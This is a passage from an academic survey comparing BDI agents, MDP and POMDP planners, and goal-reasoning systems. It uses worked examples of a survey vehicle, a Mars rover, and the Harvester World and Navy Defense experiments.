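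A BDI agent that compared fixed plans would therefore go north and disobey the optimal policy. To obey it, the agent would have to value each plan assuming that it could later revise the plan well. Simari and Parsons include an optimal reconsideration strategy in their summary of the result, but not in the proposition itself.

The propositions show that having intentions does not in itself make an agent perform worse, since an agent with the right plans would perform just as well. In practice, designers write the plans from their knowledge of the task, and the loss in performance comes from the difference between those plans and the optimal policy.

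### Intentions that are likely enough to succeed

Most designers would settle for intentions that have a reasonable chance of success. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, define this standard using MDPs. They call an agent's beliefs and intentions coherent if some MDP that fits the beliefs has a policy that achieves the intentions with probability above a threshold θ, which the designer chooses to suit the task.

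In one example, a man called Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert that costs $5. He believes he has at least a 90% chance of getting in if he goes to the ticket office, and at most a 1% chance of receiving a free ticket in the post if he stays at home. He then considers also buying a drink for $5. Both intentions can succeed only if the free ticket arrives, so they are coherent if the probability threshold θ is 0 but not if it is 0.05. At 0.05, Theo would have to give up one of them.

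News can have the same effect. If Theo hears that the band has become famous and the ticket office has almost certainly sold out, the concert alone falls below the threshold. In this framework, the agent first revises its beliefs, then its intentions to fit them.

This treats an intention as a requirement that many different policies might satisfy, which avoids the problems with fixed plans. But the MDPs that Motamed and colleagues use have no reward function, so a survey vehicle could use the test to find that it was unlikely to complete both a survey and an inspection, but not which was more valuable. Their work is also theoretical, consisting of definitions and proofs about how revision should work.

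### Why anyone accepts a heuristic

An agent cannot compute the optimal policy for most sizeable problems. Two years before their paper on the mapping, Simari and Parsons measured this difficulty in the simplified Tileworld, where an agent scores by walking to holes that appear and disappear.

On a grid with n squares on each side, the agent can be in any of n² positions, and each square either has a hole or does not. The MDP therefore has n² × 2^(n²) states. For n = 3, that is 9 × 512 = 4,608 states.

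| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 × 6 | about 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | about 10³² |

Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at n = 4, or perhaps 5, on a computer with reasonable resources. Faster computers do not help much, since going from a 6 × 6 world to a 7 × 7 world multiplies the number of states by about 11,000. A BDI agent only has to choose a hole and plan a route to it, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the world.

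To compare the two approaches on larger grids, Simari and Parsons simplified the MDP in two ways. In one version, the agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. With one hole, a 7 × 7 grid has just 2,401 states, but the agent cannot tell whether a hole is isolated or close to several others. Adding a measure of how many holes were nearby made performance worse.

The other version used a moving 7 × 7 window centred on the agent, made up of four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, each small enough to solve exactly. Each solution gave a move, and the agent took the one with the highest expected utility.

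Simari and Parsons used Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive BDI agent, which decides as it runs when to reconsider its intentions. They ran each agent 20 times at each speed of change and measured the share of holes it reached.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the best simplified MDP, which considered the three nearest holes, outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the simplified MDPs when the world changed slowly, and it never did worse. The gap narrowed when the world changed very fast, because holes disappeared before any agent could reach them.

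The second result partly reflects how much each agent could see. The moving window covered at most 49 of the 400 squares, while the BDI agent had perfect knowledge of the whole grid without using any resources to get it. An agent that can see a distant cluster of holes has an advantage however it makes decisions. Simari and Parsons call their simplifications somewhat crude and their conclusions tentative, and are unsure whether better approximations would change the result on large grids.

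The experiments suggest that the MDP agent will probably do better if the problem is small enough, or nearly small enough, to solve as an MDP. If the only MDP that can be solved leaves out most of the world, a rough plan based on all the available information can do better than an optimal policy for that simplified MDP. The state counts apply only to methods that compute an action for every state. An agent can avoid much of that work by planning a few steps ahead from its current situation.

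### Hybrid agents with changing desires

Rens and Meyer (2015) combined this kind of short-range planning with BDI goals in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI*. Rens and Moodley (2018) extended the design in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*. They argue that a POMDP agent handles uncertainty well but has to weigh all its objectives at once in a single reward function, while a BDI agent can focus on one goal at a time.

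In the basic version, the agent has a number D(g) for each goal g, which represents how strongly it desires that goal. After every action, it updates the number:

D(g) ← D(g) + 1 − satisfaction of g

Satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent calculates it from its probability distribution over states. The desire for a neglected goal therefore grows quickly, while the desire for a fully satisfied one stays the same. Desires never decrease under this rule, but they rise and fall relative to one another, and the agent's choice between them depends only on their relative strength.

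Suppose the vehicle's desire to survey is 5 and its desire to recharge is 4. The survey is going well, with a satisfaction of 0.9, but the battery is low, so satisfaction with recharging is 0.4. After three actions, the desire to survey is 5.3 and the desire to recharge is 5.8, so recharging is now the stronger desire.

Before switching goals, the vehicle checks how its satisfaction with the current intention has changed over its last few actions, because switching immediately could leave it moving back and forth between goals. If the average improvement is below a threshold, such as 0.05 per action, it adopts the most strongly desired goal as its new intention. This test applies to both stalled and achieved intentions, since satisfaction is not improving in either case.

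The agent then plans a few steps ahead, as a POMDP agent would. For an intention I, it values each action a by

α × satisfaction of I + (1 − α) × preference for a

plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. The designer chooses α, which sets the balance between achieving the intention and avoiding unpleasant or expensive actions. A vehicle could prefer quiet manoeuvres, for example, whichever goal it was pursuing.

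In Rens and Moodley's extended version, an agent can pursue several intentions at once. The designer gives each goal a weight and lists which goals are compatible. Rens and Moodley found that the goals an agent was already pursuing could keep crowding out the others, so they offer a version of the rule in which a desire stops growing while its goal is an intention. The design includes a library for storing and reusing plans, but they did not test the library.

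In one experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid had to visit the corners and collect 12 scattered items. Each trial lasted 100 actions, and most actions failed 5% of the time. The table shows averages over ten trials for three of the seven sets of weights.

| Weights | Visits to one corner | Items collected |
|---|---|---|
| All on collecting | 0.3 | 11 |
| Half on that corner, half on collecting | 4.6 | 3.5 |
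| One fifth on each corner and on collecting | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The designer can therefore steer the agent by changing the weights, but the effect is not proportional. With a fifth of the total weight, the agent produced only about a twentieth as many items as with the full weight.

In a second experiment, the agent had to keep the voltage of a battery pack within a certain range while charging spare batteries. With equal weights on the two goals, it kept the voltage in range 65.8% of the time when it could pursue both together, and 53.6% when it had to alternate. With most of the weight on charging, pursuing both together was slightly worse, at 50% compared with 52%.

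These tests show that the design works, but they do not compare it with an ordinary POMDP or BDI agent, so they cannot show that the combination is better than either. The designer also supplies the full list of goals. The agent can decide that it is time to recharge, but it cannot form a goal that is not on the list.

### A change of goal as a change of reward

In the hybrid agent's planner, the intention is part of the formula that serves as a reward function, so adopting a new intention changes the planner's objective. The mapping between policies and intentions does not include such a change, because it compares a BDI agent with the best policy for a single fixed reward function.

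This suggests that goal reasoning can be described in MDP terms as an agent's ability to adapt its own reward function. When the survey vehicle detects pings, it would replace its reward for surveying with a reward for reaching the safe point, then compute a new policy.

Changing the numbers in a reward function does not always change the goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language, whose meaning is the set of preferences they express. In the earlier example, a completed survey had a reward of 100 and a lost vehicle −200. Halving both numbers would leave the goal unchanged, and withdrawing would still be the best policy. Setting the reward for a lost vehicle to 0 would change the goal. Carrying on would then be worth 70 and withdrawing about 66, so the vehicle would carry on.

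Abel and Ho also describe a proof that a reward function that depends only on the current state cannot express some preferences. Suppose the operator wants the vehicle to survey two strips with the same sensor, and does not mind whether it uses sonar or a camera. Let the discounted rewards on the two strips be s₁ and s₂ for sonar, and c₁ and c₂ for the camera. The acceptable policies are worth s₁ + s₂ and c₁ + c₂, and the unacceptable ones s₁ + c₂ and c₁ + s₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this problem by including in the state which sensor the vehicle used first.

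In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) formally models an agent that selects its own reward function. The agent chooses a goal state g, and its reward is 1 when it reaches g and 0 otherwise. A meta-MDP sits above this ordinary MDP, and its actions are choices of goal. Each state of the meta-MDP consists of the current goal and any facts about the agent that are relevant to the choice, such as what it has learned so far.

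Gershman points out that any such two-level model can be rewritten as a single MDP with a larger state. Keeping the two levels separate reduces computation. If the vehicle has 1,000 possible positions and 20 possible goals, the single MDP has 20,000 combinations of position and goal. Once the vehicle has chosen a goal, it needs a policy for only 1,000 positions. But it may then persist with a poor goal, a risk that a BDI agent also takes when it commits to an intention.

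The meta-MDP needs a standard for choosing goals, and an agent that simply maximised its reward would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that the agent should prefer goals where it expects to do better than its current estimate:

U = V − V̂

Here V is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. If reaching a familiar bay has a value of 0.8 and the vehicle already knows this, U is 0. If reaching an unfamiliar inlet has a value of 0.6 but the vehicle's estimate is only 0.2, U is 0.4, so it chooses the inlet. Once it has learned the route, U for the inlet drops and the vehicle chooses another goal.

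This would suit an agent meant to keep learning, but it would be less useful to a navy, because the vehicle would stop choosing regions it already knew how to survey. Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to V itself, but the designer has to set that weight. The agent now chooses its own goals, but by a fixed rule that someone else wrote.

An agent that chooses its own rewards could also decide that every state is rewarding and do nothing. Gershman's rule discourages this because rewards that the agent fully expects give it no positive surprise.

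Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a more general result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An agent's ability to change its own utility function is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges them by its current utility function. A vehicle rewarded for surveying a region would then refuse to replace that reward with one for keeping its clock running, because the region would remain unsurveyed.

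By the same reasoning, if the vehicle's only reward were for surveying, it would not drop the survey when the convoy changed its route. To do that, it would need a broader reward that included the convoy's safety, and it could then treat the survey as a means to that end. The broader reward would stay fixed, and only the narrower one would change.

A designer might prefer to put the changing goal into the state and write one reward function that covers every case. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) puts an agent's goal in the state, so a developer's update to the goal becomes a change of state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the single-reward approach for people whose preferences change, and argues that a model with explicitly changing rewards makes the value judgements involved easier to examine. Even if the survey vehicle's goal is part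 of the state, somebody still has to decide whether a night spent circling the safe point counts as a failed survey or a successful retreat.

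## Planners that choose among goals, and whether a separate goal reasoner is needed

A classical planner receives a single goal and fails unless it can achieve all of it. Planning researchers therefore built planners that choose which goals to achieve, accept new goals during execution and prepare for goals that nobody has set yet. Some of them concluded that such a planner makes a separate goal reasoner unnecessary, much as an agent has no need to replace its goal if one reward function covers every case.

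### Choosing goals within a budget

*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes NASA missions that have more goals than they can achieve. Astronomers request more observations than a space telescope can make, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than it can reach. In oversubscription planning, each goal has a value and each action has a cost. The planner looks for the most valuable set of goals it can achieve within a fixed budget.

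In Smith's example, a rover can drive to three rocks. From its starting point, reaching rock 1 or rock 2 takes 4 units of energy, and reaching rock 3 takes 6. Driving between rocks 1 and 2 takes 2. Collecting a sample uses 3 units and taking an image uses 1. The geologists want samples from rocks 1 and 3 and images of rocks 1 and 2.

Suppose the rover has 9 units of energy. The sample from rock 3 is worth 7, the sample from rock 1 is worth 5, and each image is worth 3.

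| Goals achieved | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from rock 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 7 |
| Images of rocks 1 and 2 | 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 6 |
| Sample and image from rock 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 8 |
| Sample from rock 1, images of rocks 1 and 2 | 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11 | 11 |

The last set exceeds the budget, so the rover should take the sample and image from rock 1. A planner that worked through the goals in order of value would use the whole budget on rock 3. Smith notes that a simple priority order can work for a satellite, where the resources needed for one observation don't depend on the others.

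Estimating the cost of each goal separately doesn't work either. From the starting point, sampling rock 1 costs 7 and photographing it costs 5, for a total of 12, but doing both costs only 8 because the rover makes the journey once. Smith therefore has the computer first solve a simplified routing problem, in which a traveller collects as many prizes as possible on limited fuel. The full planner uses the solution to decide which goals to try and in what order.

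A budget can also shrink after the agent has made its plan. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, consider cases where the agent may use only the actions of its original plan, in their original order. Their method removes the actions that support the least valuable goals. A survey vehicle with a weak battery might skip its photographs but still survey the strips in the planned order. Finding the best reduction can take a lot of computation, because the decision problem is NP-complete.

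These methods need a value for every goal, and users may not be able to supply one. The tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) separates hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from soft goals, which are optional. It assigns no values to the soft goals, on the assumption that users' preferences are difficult to elicit and don't fit a utility function.

An oversubscription planner can drop an inspection when the battery is low and take it up again when there is enough power. It is choosing among top-level goals, but someone has to list those goals first. When the vehicle detects pings, the planner will consider a retreat only if safety is among its goals or costs.

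### Goals that arrive during execution

In continual planning, new goals arrive while the agent is still working on earlier ones. *Anticipatory On-Line Planning* (Burns, Benton and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a dispatcher who controls several unmanned aircraft. Requests to observe strips of land arrive at random, and the dispatcher wants to serve each one quickly.

They model this as an MDP in which each state ⟨w, g⟩ combines the world state w with the current set of goals g. The aircraft always do what the dispatcher tells them, so the only uncertainty is which requests will arrive. A new request changes g, and the planner treats this like any other change of state.

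A reactive planner waits for a request before it plans, whereas an anticipatory planner can use that time to move an aircraft closer to where requests are likely. Burns and colleagues' planner samples possible sequences of future requests, works out the cost of each available action in each sequence, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

They tested it on 100 sequences of requests on a 7 × 7 grid, with one to three aircraft. They scaled the scores so that a simple greedy planner got 0 and a planner given every future request in advance got 1. The reactive planner usually scored about 0. The anticipatory planner's median score reached 0.52 in its best setting, but in some settings it did worse than the greedy planner in up to 14 of the 100 runs. It was also given the exact probabilities of requests arriving, which a real dispatcher would have to estimate.

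The method took a tenth of a second per action in the hardest setting. Solving the MDP exactly would be much slower, because even a 3 × 3 grid with at most four requests at a time has nearly 70 million states. A standard MDP solver did no better on that grid than the reactive planner, though it had about a hundred times as long to plan.

Household robots face a similar problem, because the state a robot leaves a room in affects its next task. The method in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of the next one.

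For the survey vehicle, suppose that ending the survey on the east side of the region takes 10 hours and ending it on the west side takes 11. There is a 70% chance that the operator will next ask for an inspection, which would take 5 hours from the east side and 2 from the west. Otherwise the vehicle will go home, which takes 1 hour from the east and 3 from the west. The expected totals are:

- east: 10 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 13.8 hours;
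- west: 11 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 13.3 hours.

The vehicle should therefore end on the west side, even though the survey itself takes longer.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot that has no current task. The robot looks for the state from which its next task will take the least effort on average, and rearranges its surroundings to reach that state. A survey vehicle between missions could similarly move to a good waiting position. Nobody assigned it that goal, so the planner has in a sense produced its own. But the position is useful only as preparation for other tasks the vehicle expects to receive.

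### Hierarchical goal networks

A planner can also keep track of several goals itself. In the 2013 workshop volume that Aha co-edited, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues describe planning with hierarchical goal networks. A goal network is a set of goals, some of which the agent must achieve before others. The designer supplies methods that break a goal into subgoals. For example, a method for sending a crate to another city might have the subgoals of getting it to the local airport, then to the other city's airport, and then to its destination.

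Their planner repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a goal that doesn't have to wait for another.
2. If the goal is already true, the planner removes it from the network.
3. Otherwise, the planner chooses an action or a method that could help. An action changes the predicted state, while a method adds its subgoals ahead of the goal.
4. The planner has a complete plan when the network is empty. If nothing applies, it goes back and tries another choice.

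Hierarchical task networks, an older approach, break down tasks instead of goals. A task is a name, such as "deliver crate", and need not specify a state of the world. Shivashankar and colleagues described five test problems both ways. The goal versions needed 1,120 symbols in total and the task versions 2,138. However, one problem accounted for most of the difference, and in another the goal version was nearly twice as long.

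A clearer advantage of goals is that the planner still has something to aim for when the designer's methods run out. An extended version of the planner looks for landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in any solution, and uses them as subgoals. If that fails too, it searches through individual actions. In a warehouse test, it could handle up to 32 packages with only one of the designer's methods. With all the methods, it solved every problem, including those with 80 packages.

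In GDA, the goal manager keeps a ranked list of goals outside the planner. Shivashankar and colleagues suggest moving this list into the planner's goal network, since the best way to compare goals is often to make a plan for each. For instance, a planner could find that surveying region A first would leave a vehicle unable to reach region B. They also suggest giving each goal a utility that could change over time. They did not test either idea.

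### A minimal model of a changing goal

The continual planner treats a new goal as part of the state. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues keep goals separate and look for the smallest addition to classical planning that would let an agent change them. They list eight standard assumptions, such as a fully visible world and actions with definite results, and add a ninth that planning researchers had left unstated, that the goal stays the same. In their view, goal reasoning differs from planning because it drops this ninth assumption.

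Their model has rules for changing goals that look much like actions. Each rule r has a precondition PRE(r), a set of conditions to add to the goal, ADD(r), and a set to delete, DEL(r). If PRE(r) holds in the current goal g or state s, the new goal is

β(g, r, s) = (g \ DEL(r)) ∪ ADD(r)

and otherwise the goal stays the same. In an adventure game, suppose the player's goal is to reach the castle. The player meets a baker who needs flour. A rule for such requests applies when the two are in the same place, and it adds the condition that the baker has flour. The planner now has to find a way to deliver the flour and reach the castle.

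A full problem also includes invariants, which are conditions the agent should keep true. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues propose that an agent needs to reason about its goals only when an invariant fails. This works for a vehicle that hears pings, because "no hostile vessel in range" is an obvious invariant. It works less well when the convoy changes its route. The vehicle is still safe and its battery is still charged, so it would not reconsider the survey unless somebody had written an invariant about the convoy.

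The model precisely defines a change of goal but does not include an algorithm for choosing among the rules. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also leave open whether some goal reasoning problems cannot be translated systematically into planning problems. A translation like the dispatcher's, which includes the goal set in the state, would work for many goal reasoning problems but would enlarge the state space.

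### Looking for goals that nobody listed

Researchers have recently tried to remove the need for a complete list of goals. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods for working out what would happen if part of a planning problem were different. That part can be the facts and objects used to describe the problem, the actions, the initial state or the goal.

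A planner can work out in advance which changes in the world would allow a better plan, and then watch for them. For example, if a new road would shorten a truck's route, the planner can monitor whether the road has opened. Its goal stays the same, but it can notice an opportunity even while its current plan is working.

Other methods change the goal. Pozanco and colleagues describe a truck that has to deliver two packages and uses more fuel than it expected. It could deliver only one, or leave both at a depot that is reasonably close to their destinations. In earlier work, they generated such alternatives during execution without a prepared list, and scored each candidate on three criteria:

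- how far it is from the original goal;
- how well it fits the actions the agent has already carried out;
- how much it would cost to achieve.

The designer can adjust the weight of each criterion. If cost is weighted too heavily, the best candidate will be whatever is already true, and the truck will stop. If distance from the original goal is weighted too heavily, the truck may choose a delivery it can barely make. The designer also has to decide what makes two goals close. Leaving both packages at the depot is closer in miles, but a customer who urgently needs one of them might prefer the other option.

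According to Pozanco and colleagues, very few systems can change more than one part of the problem, and the field has no systematic way to compare the alternatives. For example, an agent facing a closed road might change its destination or ask for another vehicle, but there is no general method for choosing between them. Pozanco and colleagues would like planners to make this choice themselves, which would make planners even more like goal reasoners.

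### The case against a separate goal reasoner

Wheeler Ruml, who worked with Burns on the anticipatory planner, has argued in work with two other colleagues that the planner can do the goal reasoning itself. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (2017), Paredes and Ruml accept that some problems require goal reasoning but deny that it needs a separate component. McKenney and Ruml go further and describe a single capable planner as a better solution than GDA.

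They propose replacing the agent's goals with costs for certain events, and giving the agent the single goal of minimising its total cost. The agent also tracks which states of the world are consistent with its observations. The parts of GDA then have rough counterparts in the planner.

| Part of GDA | Counterpart in the planner |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | An observation rules out some of the worlds the agent thought possible |
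| Explanation | The worlds that remain |
| Goal formulation | The best course of action in each possible world |
| Goal management | A comparison of average costs |

The planner in both papers uses hindsight optimisation, the method that Burns and colleagues applied to future requests. Here it also covers hidden facts about the present. Before every move, the agent does the following:

1. It samples a number of complete worlds that fit what it knows. Each sample fixes all the uncertain details, such as the positions of hidden vessels and the outcomes of chance events.
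2. It takes one of its available actions and simulates it in each sampled world.
3. In each world, an ordinary deterministic planner finds the cheapest way to continue, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
4. The agent averages these costs to get a score for the action, and repeats the process for its other actions.
5. It carries out the action with the lowest score, observes the result, updates its beliefs and starts again.

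Suppose the survey vehicle would lose 100 points if a hostile vessel destroyed it, and 4 points for the delay if it retreated. For simplicity, assume that any hostile vessel nearby will destroy it if it carries on. The vehicle hears an engine and samples 30 worlds, one of which contains a hostile vessel. Carrying on would lose 100/30, or about 3.3, points on average, which is less than the 4 points for retreating, so the vehicle continues. Then it hears pings, and 20 of the next 30 worlds contain a hostile vessel. Carrying on would now lose about 67 points on average, so the vehicle retreats.

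This is the same behavior as that of Aha's vehicle, but it doesn't require a rule connecting pings to the goal of reaching a safe point. The vehicle still needs a model in which pings make a hostile vessel more likely, and someone has to set the penalties for delay and destruction.

### A weakness of planning with hindsight

Hindsight optimisation is an approximation. Ideally, an agent would look for the one plan with the lowest expected cost, given that it doesn't know which world it is in. The method instead finds the best plan for each world separately and averages their costs:

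- ideal: min over plans of E[cost];
- hindsight: E[min over plans of cost].

The second figure is never higher than the first and is often too optimistic, because each plan relies on facts the agent doesn't know.

For example, the vehicle has to go home through one of two channels, and it doesn't know which one is mined. Entering the mined channel costs 100, a sonar scan that would reveal the mines costs 1, and waiting costs 0.5. In every sampled world, the planner already knows where the mines are, so it can wait and then take the safe channel for a total of 0.5. Scanning first would cost 1, and entering a channel at once would cost 50 on average. The vehicle therefore waits, then makes the same comparison at the next step and waits again, when it should have scanned.

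*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) identifies this as a general problem with planners that simplify uncertainty this way, since they place no value on gathering information. Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that hindsight optimisation may not find the best action even with unlimited samples. But this is a flaw in the algorithm, and McKenney and Ruml's argument does not depend on that algorithm. They mention approximate POMDP planners as an alternative, and a planner that represents the agent's uncertainty properly would account for the value of the scan.

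### Harvester World

Klenk and colleagues ran their second test of ARTUE in a strategy game. Paredes and Ruml recreated the main features of three scenarios from that game in a small grid world. A harvester collects food and brings it to a base. A defender sometimes accompanies the harvester, and an enemy may be hunting it. The agent earns 50 points for each delivery. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 whenever the harvester is on the same square as the enemy. The agent can detect an enemy from only one square away.

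They ran three small experiments:

- **Gathering:** On a strip of ten squares, the harvester set off for food at position 7. It found food at position 4 on the way and took that back to the base instead.
- **Escort:** In ten different worlds, the agent explored and collected food for 100 steps. Paredes and Ruml describe one step at which it sent the defender along with the harvester before it had seen an enemy.
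- **Exploring:** In a single world with two sources of food, hidden obstacles blocked every path to one of them. The harvester discovered this, gave up on that source and went for the other.

In each case, an observer might say that the agent had formed or changed a goal, though the program contained no goal reasoner. Paredes and Ruml relate the agent's behaviour to the steps of a goal's life-cycle. When the agent samples a world with food at position 0, it in effect formulates the goal of fetching that food. It selects a goal when it works out which food to collect first, and re-evaluates that goal after every move.

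These are demonstrations, and Paredes and Ruml did not compare the planner with any other agent or report its scores. The planner also had some help in choosing what to do. To save time, its deterministic part considered only a few large steps chosen by a person, such as taking the harvester to the nearest food or back to the base. Each of these steps is effectively a goal. The agent also had exact information about how the enemy would move.

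### Navy Defense

McKenney and Ruml's later experiment is larger and includes competing strategies. A Navy ship has to protect four cargo ships against one to three submarines on a 7 × 7 grid. The cargo ships follow fixed rectangular routes. The Navy ship can stay where it is or move one square, and it automatically damages any submarine within one square. It can't see submarines further away, and it knows only the maximum number of submarines, not how many there are.

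Every vessel can survive one hit and sinks after the second. The agent tries to minimise the following costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Navy ship moves | 1 |
| The Navy ship survives a hit | 10 |
| The Navy ship sinks | 40 |
| A cargo ship survives a hit | 20 |
| A cargo ship sinks | 80 |

The agent earns no points for sinking a submarine, so its only reason to sink one is that the submarine might otherwise attack a ship. A move carries a 1-point penalty, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a 20-point hit on a cargo ship by more than 5 percentage points. If the last step of a run will destroy either the Navy ship or a cargo ship, the agent should sacrifice the Navy ship.

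McKenney and Ruml compared their planner, Hindsight, with six other strategies:

- Static never moves.
- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Patrol follows a fixed rectangle, like the cargo ships.
- Reactive patrols until a submarine attacks a nearby cargo ship, then goes to protect that ship.
- Paranoid plans like Hindsight but never updates its beliefs, so it never learns where the submarines are.
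- Omniscient plans ahead in the same way but can see every submarine.

They generated 200 random worlds and ran each strategy three times in each world, for 30 time steps. Hindsight sampled 30 possible worlds before every move and looked five steps ahead. Its average cost was lower than that of every other strategy except Omniscient, which had information no real agent would have.

The ship also began to patrol, although nobody had programmed it to. Staying still carries no penalty, but in many of the sampled worlds a submarine is approaching a cargo ship somewhere else, so the ship does better by moving between the cargo ships. In another example, the agent initially believed there were no submarines and stayed where it was. When two cargo ships came under attack at the same time, it revised its beliefs and changed its behaviour.

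Paranoid did much better than Reactive even though it never learned from what it observed, so much of the benefit came from anticipating possible attacks. GDA in its original form does little of this, because it looks for a new goal after something unexpected has happened.

The agent's model of the submarines was also slightly wrong. In the model, a submarine chose a cargo ship at random and hunted it until the ship sank, while the actual submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner. The planner worked despite this error, so it does not need a perfect model of its adversaries.

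### Whether the experiments refute goal-driven autonomy

McKenney and Ruml write that hindsight optimisation works just as well as GDA, but they did not run a GDA agent in Navy Defense. Their planner beat Patrol and Reactive, which resemble the two simpler agents that ARTUE beat in the Navy simulator. The planner and ARTUE were tested in different simulations, so these results don't show which is better.

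The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that GDA is *necessary*, because countering that claim only requires another design that performs well on the same sort of problem. McKenney and Ruml make this point with their comparison with a carburettor. ARTUE's worse performance without its goal reasoner only shows that ARTUE was built to rely on one. Likewise, the planner's success without a goal reasoner on a grid of 49 squares doesn't show that a goal reasoner would be useless to a vehicle that spends weeks at sea.

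Navy Defense also covers only part of what ARTUE had to do. It resembles the scenarios with hidden submarines, but has nothing like the storm and the sinking ship in Iceberg. McKenney and Ruml suggest adding rescues in future work. They would have to add the possibility of rescues to the planner's model, along with a cost for leaving people in the water. An expert did much the same for ARTUE by writing a principle about rescues.

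The planner would probably make better use of that knowledge. ARTUE ranks goals by fixed intensities, so if rescuing people ranks above delivering cargo, it does so no matter how far away the sinking ship is. A planner can consider the length of the journey, the chance of arriving in time and what will happen to the cargo. McKenney and Ruml argue that only a planner can properly estimate the downsides of each outcome in the current situation. Wilson and Aha's criticism of their own underwater vehicle supports this argument.

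### Events outside the model

Hindsight optimisation can prepare only for events that its model can generate. If the survey vehicle's model contains no fishing nets, none of the sampled worlds will contain any.

The example of a simulated car skidding on ice, from Aha's workshop volume, shows why this matters. The car's agent has a rule that gives safety goals priority whenever its predictions have failed for actions it would need in a new plan. A hindsight planner whose model assumed normal steering would compare several ways to turn the wheel and predict that each would work. Averaging over more worlds would not help, because every world would contain the same mistake.

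A designer could give the planner a model in which the controls sometimes fail for unknown reasons. After the failed turn, the planner would assign a higher probability to a control failure and might choose to brake. This is reasonable, but the designer has to estimate how often the controls fail and what the car does when they do. The rule about safety goals requires less knowledge, though somebody had to foresee that actions might stop working and write the safety rules in advance.

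So neither design can deal with a completely unforeseen event by itself. GDA's advantage is that it treats a failed expectation as a reason to stop relying on the current plan, even when no explanation is available. A planner that monitors its own predictions can have the same safeguard, but it then contains a discrepancy detector that does more than update its beliefs.

### The cost of planning for everything

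Looking ahead over all possible goals takes a lot of computation. In Navy Defense, the ship has up to five options at each step, and the planner looks five steps beyond each of them in 30 worlds. Without shortcuts, it would have to consider 5 × 30 × 5⁵ = 468,750 sequences before every move. Looking ten steps ahead would raise this to about 1.5 billion. McKenney and Ruml's program avoids much of this work by discarding unpromising sequences and storing earlier results. The simulation also pauses while the agent plans.

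Better algorithms help but have not removed the difficulty. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) still describes finding good policies within a limited planning time as a major challenge.

Committing to one goal, as a BDI agent does, reduces the amount of planning. Paredes and Ruml accept that a single planner would not perform well in truly huge problems, such as those faced by emergency responders or battalion commanders. They propose several planners that work at different levels of detail, and describe three ways to connect them:

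- The upper planner's actions become goals for the lower one. "Rescue survivors" is an action in the upper plan, and the lower planner works out how to do it.
- The upper plan limits the states that the lower planner considers. A rough route through a city, for instance, rules out all the streets that are far from it.
- The upper planner provides only estimates of cost, which the lower planner can use to depart from the rough plan when a better option appears.

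In the first arrangement, the upper planner decides which goals to pursue and the lower planner pursues them, which is very close to pairing a goal reasoner with a planner. The methods still differ, because the upper level compares predicted costs instead of applying rules. The remaining disagreement is about how a separate level should set goals, not whether an agent benefits from having one. McKenney and Ruml concede that their planner's decisions could be called goal reasoning, and insist only that choosing well requires planning.

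### Explaining a decision to an operator

If an operator wants to know why a vehicle has abandoned its survey, an agent with explicit goals can report that it is heading for the safe point because a hostile vessel is in range, while a hindsight planner can report that this move had an average cost of 4 and the alternative 67. The operator could ask what happened in the sampled worlds, but would then have to interpret 30 different plans.

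Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems*, consider explanation one of the main reasons to use goals. They note that goal networks are theoretically no more powerful than task networks whose methods can refer to the state of the world. But a robot with a goal network can explain that it opened a door to deliver an item. People can also check whether it achieved each goal, because a goal describes a state of the world. One of their projects, Polaris, lets users draw a network of goals for a robot and shows them the resulting plan.

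An agent does not need a separate goal reasoner to report its goals. A planner that searches through a goal network, such as Shivashankar and colleagues' planner, could report the goals it had chosen. The argument is therefore against hiding every goal inside one cost function, not against letting a planner choose among goals. Neither of Ruml's papers tests whether operators can understand or predict what the planner does, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

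### Whether some criterion must stay fixed

McKenney and Ruml describe minimising cost as the agent's single goal. Patrolling and chasing a submarine are subgoals. A user supplies the main goal and it never changes, so the two assumptions that goal reasoning was supposed to relax still hold for the top-level goal. If the navy decided halfway through that the cargo was worthless, the ship would keep protecting it because its goal would not change.

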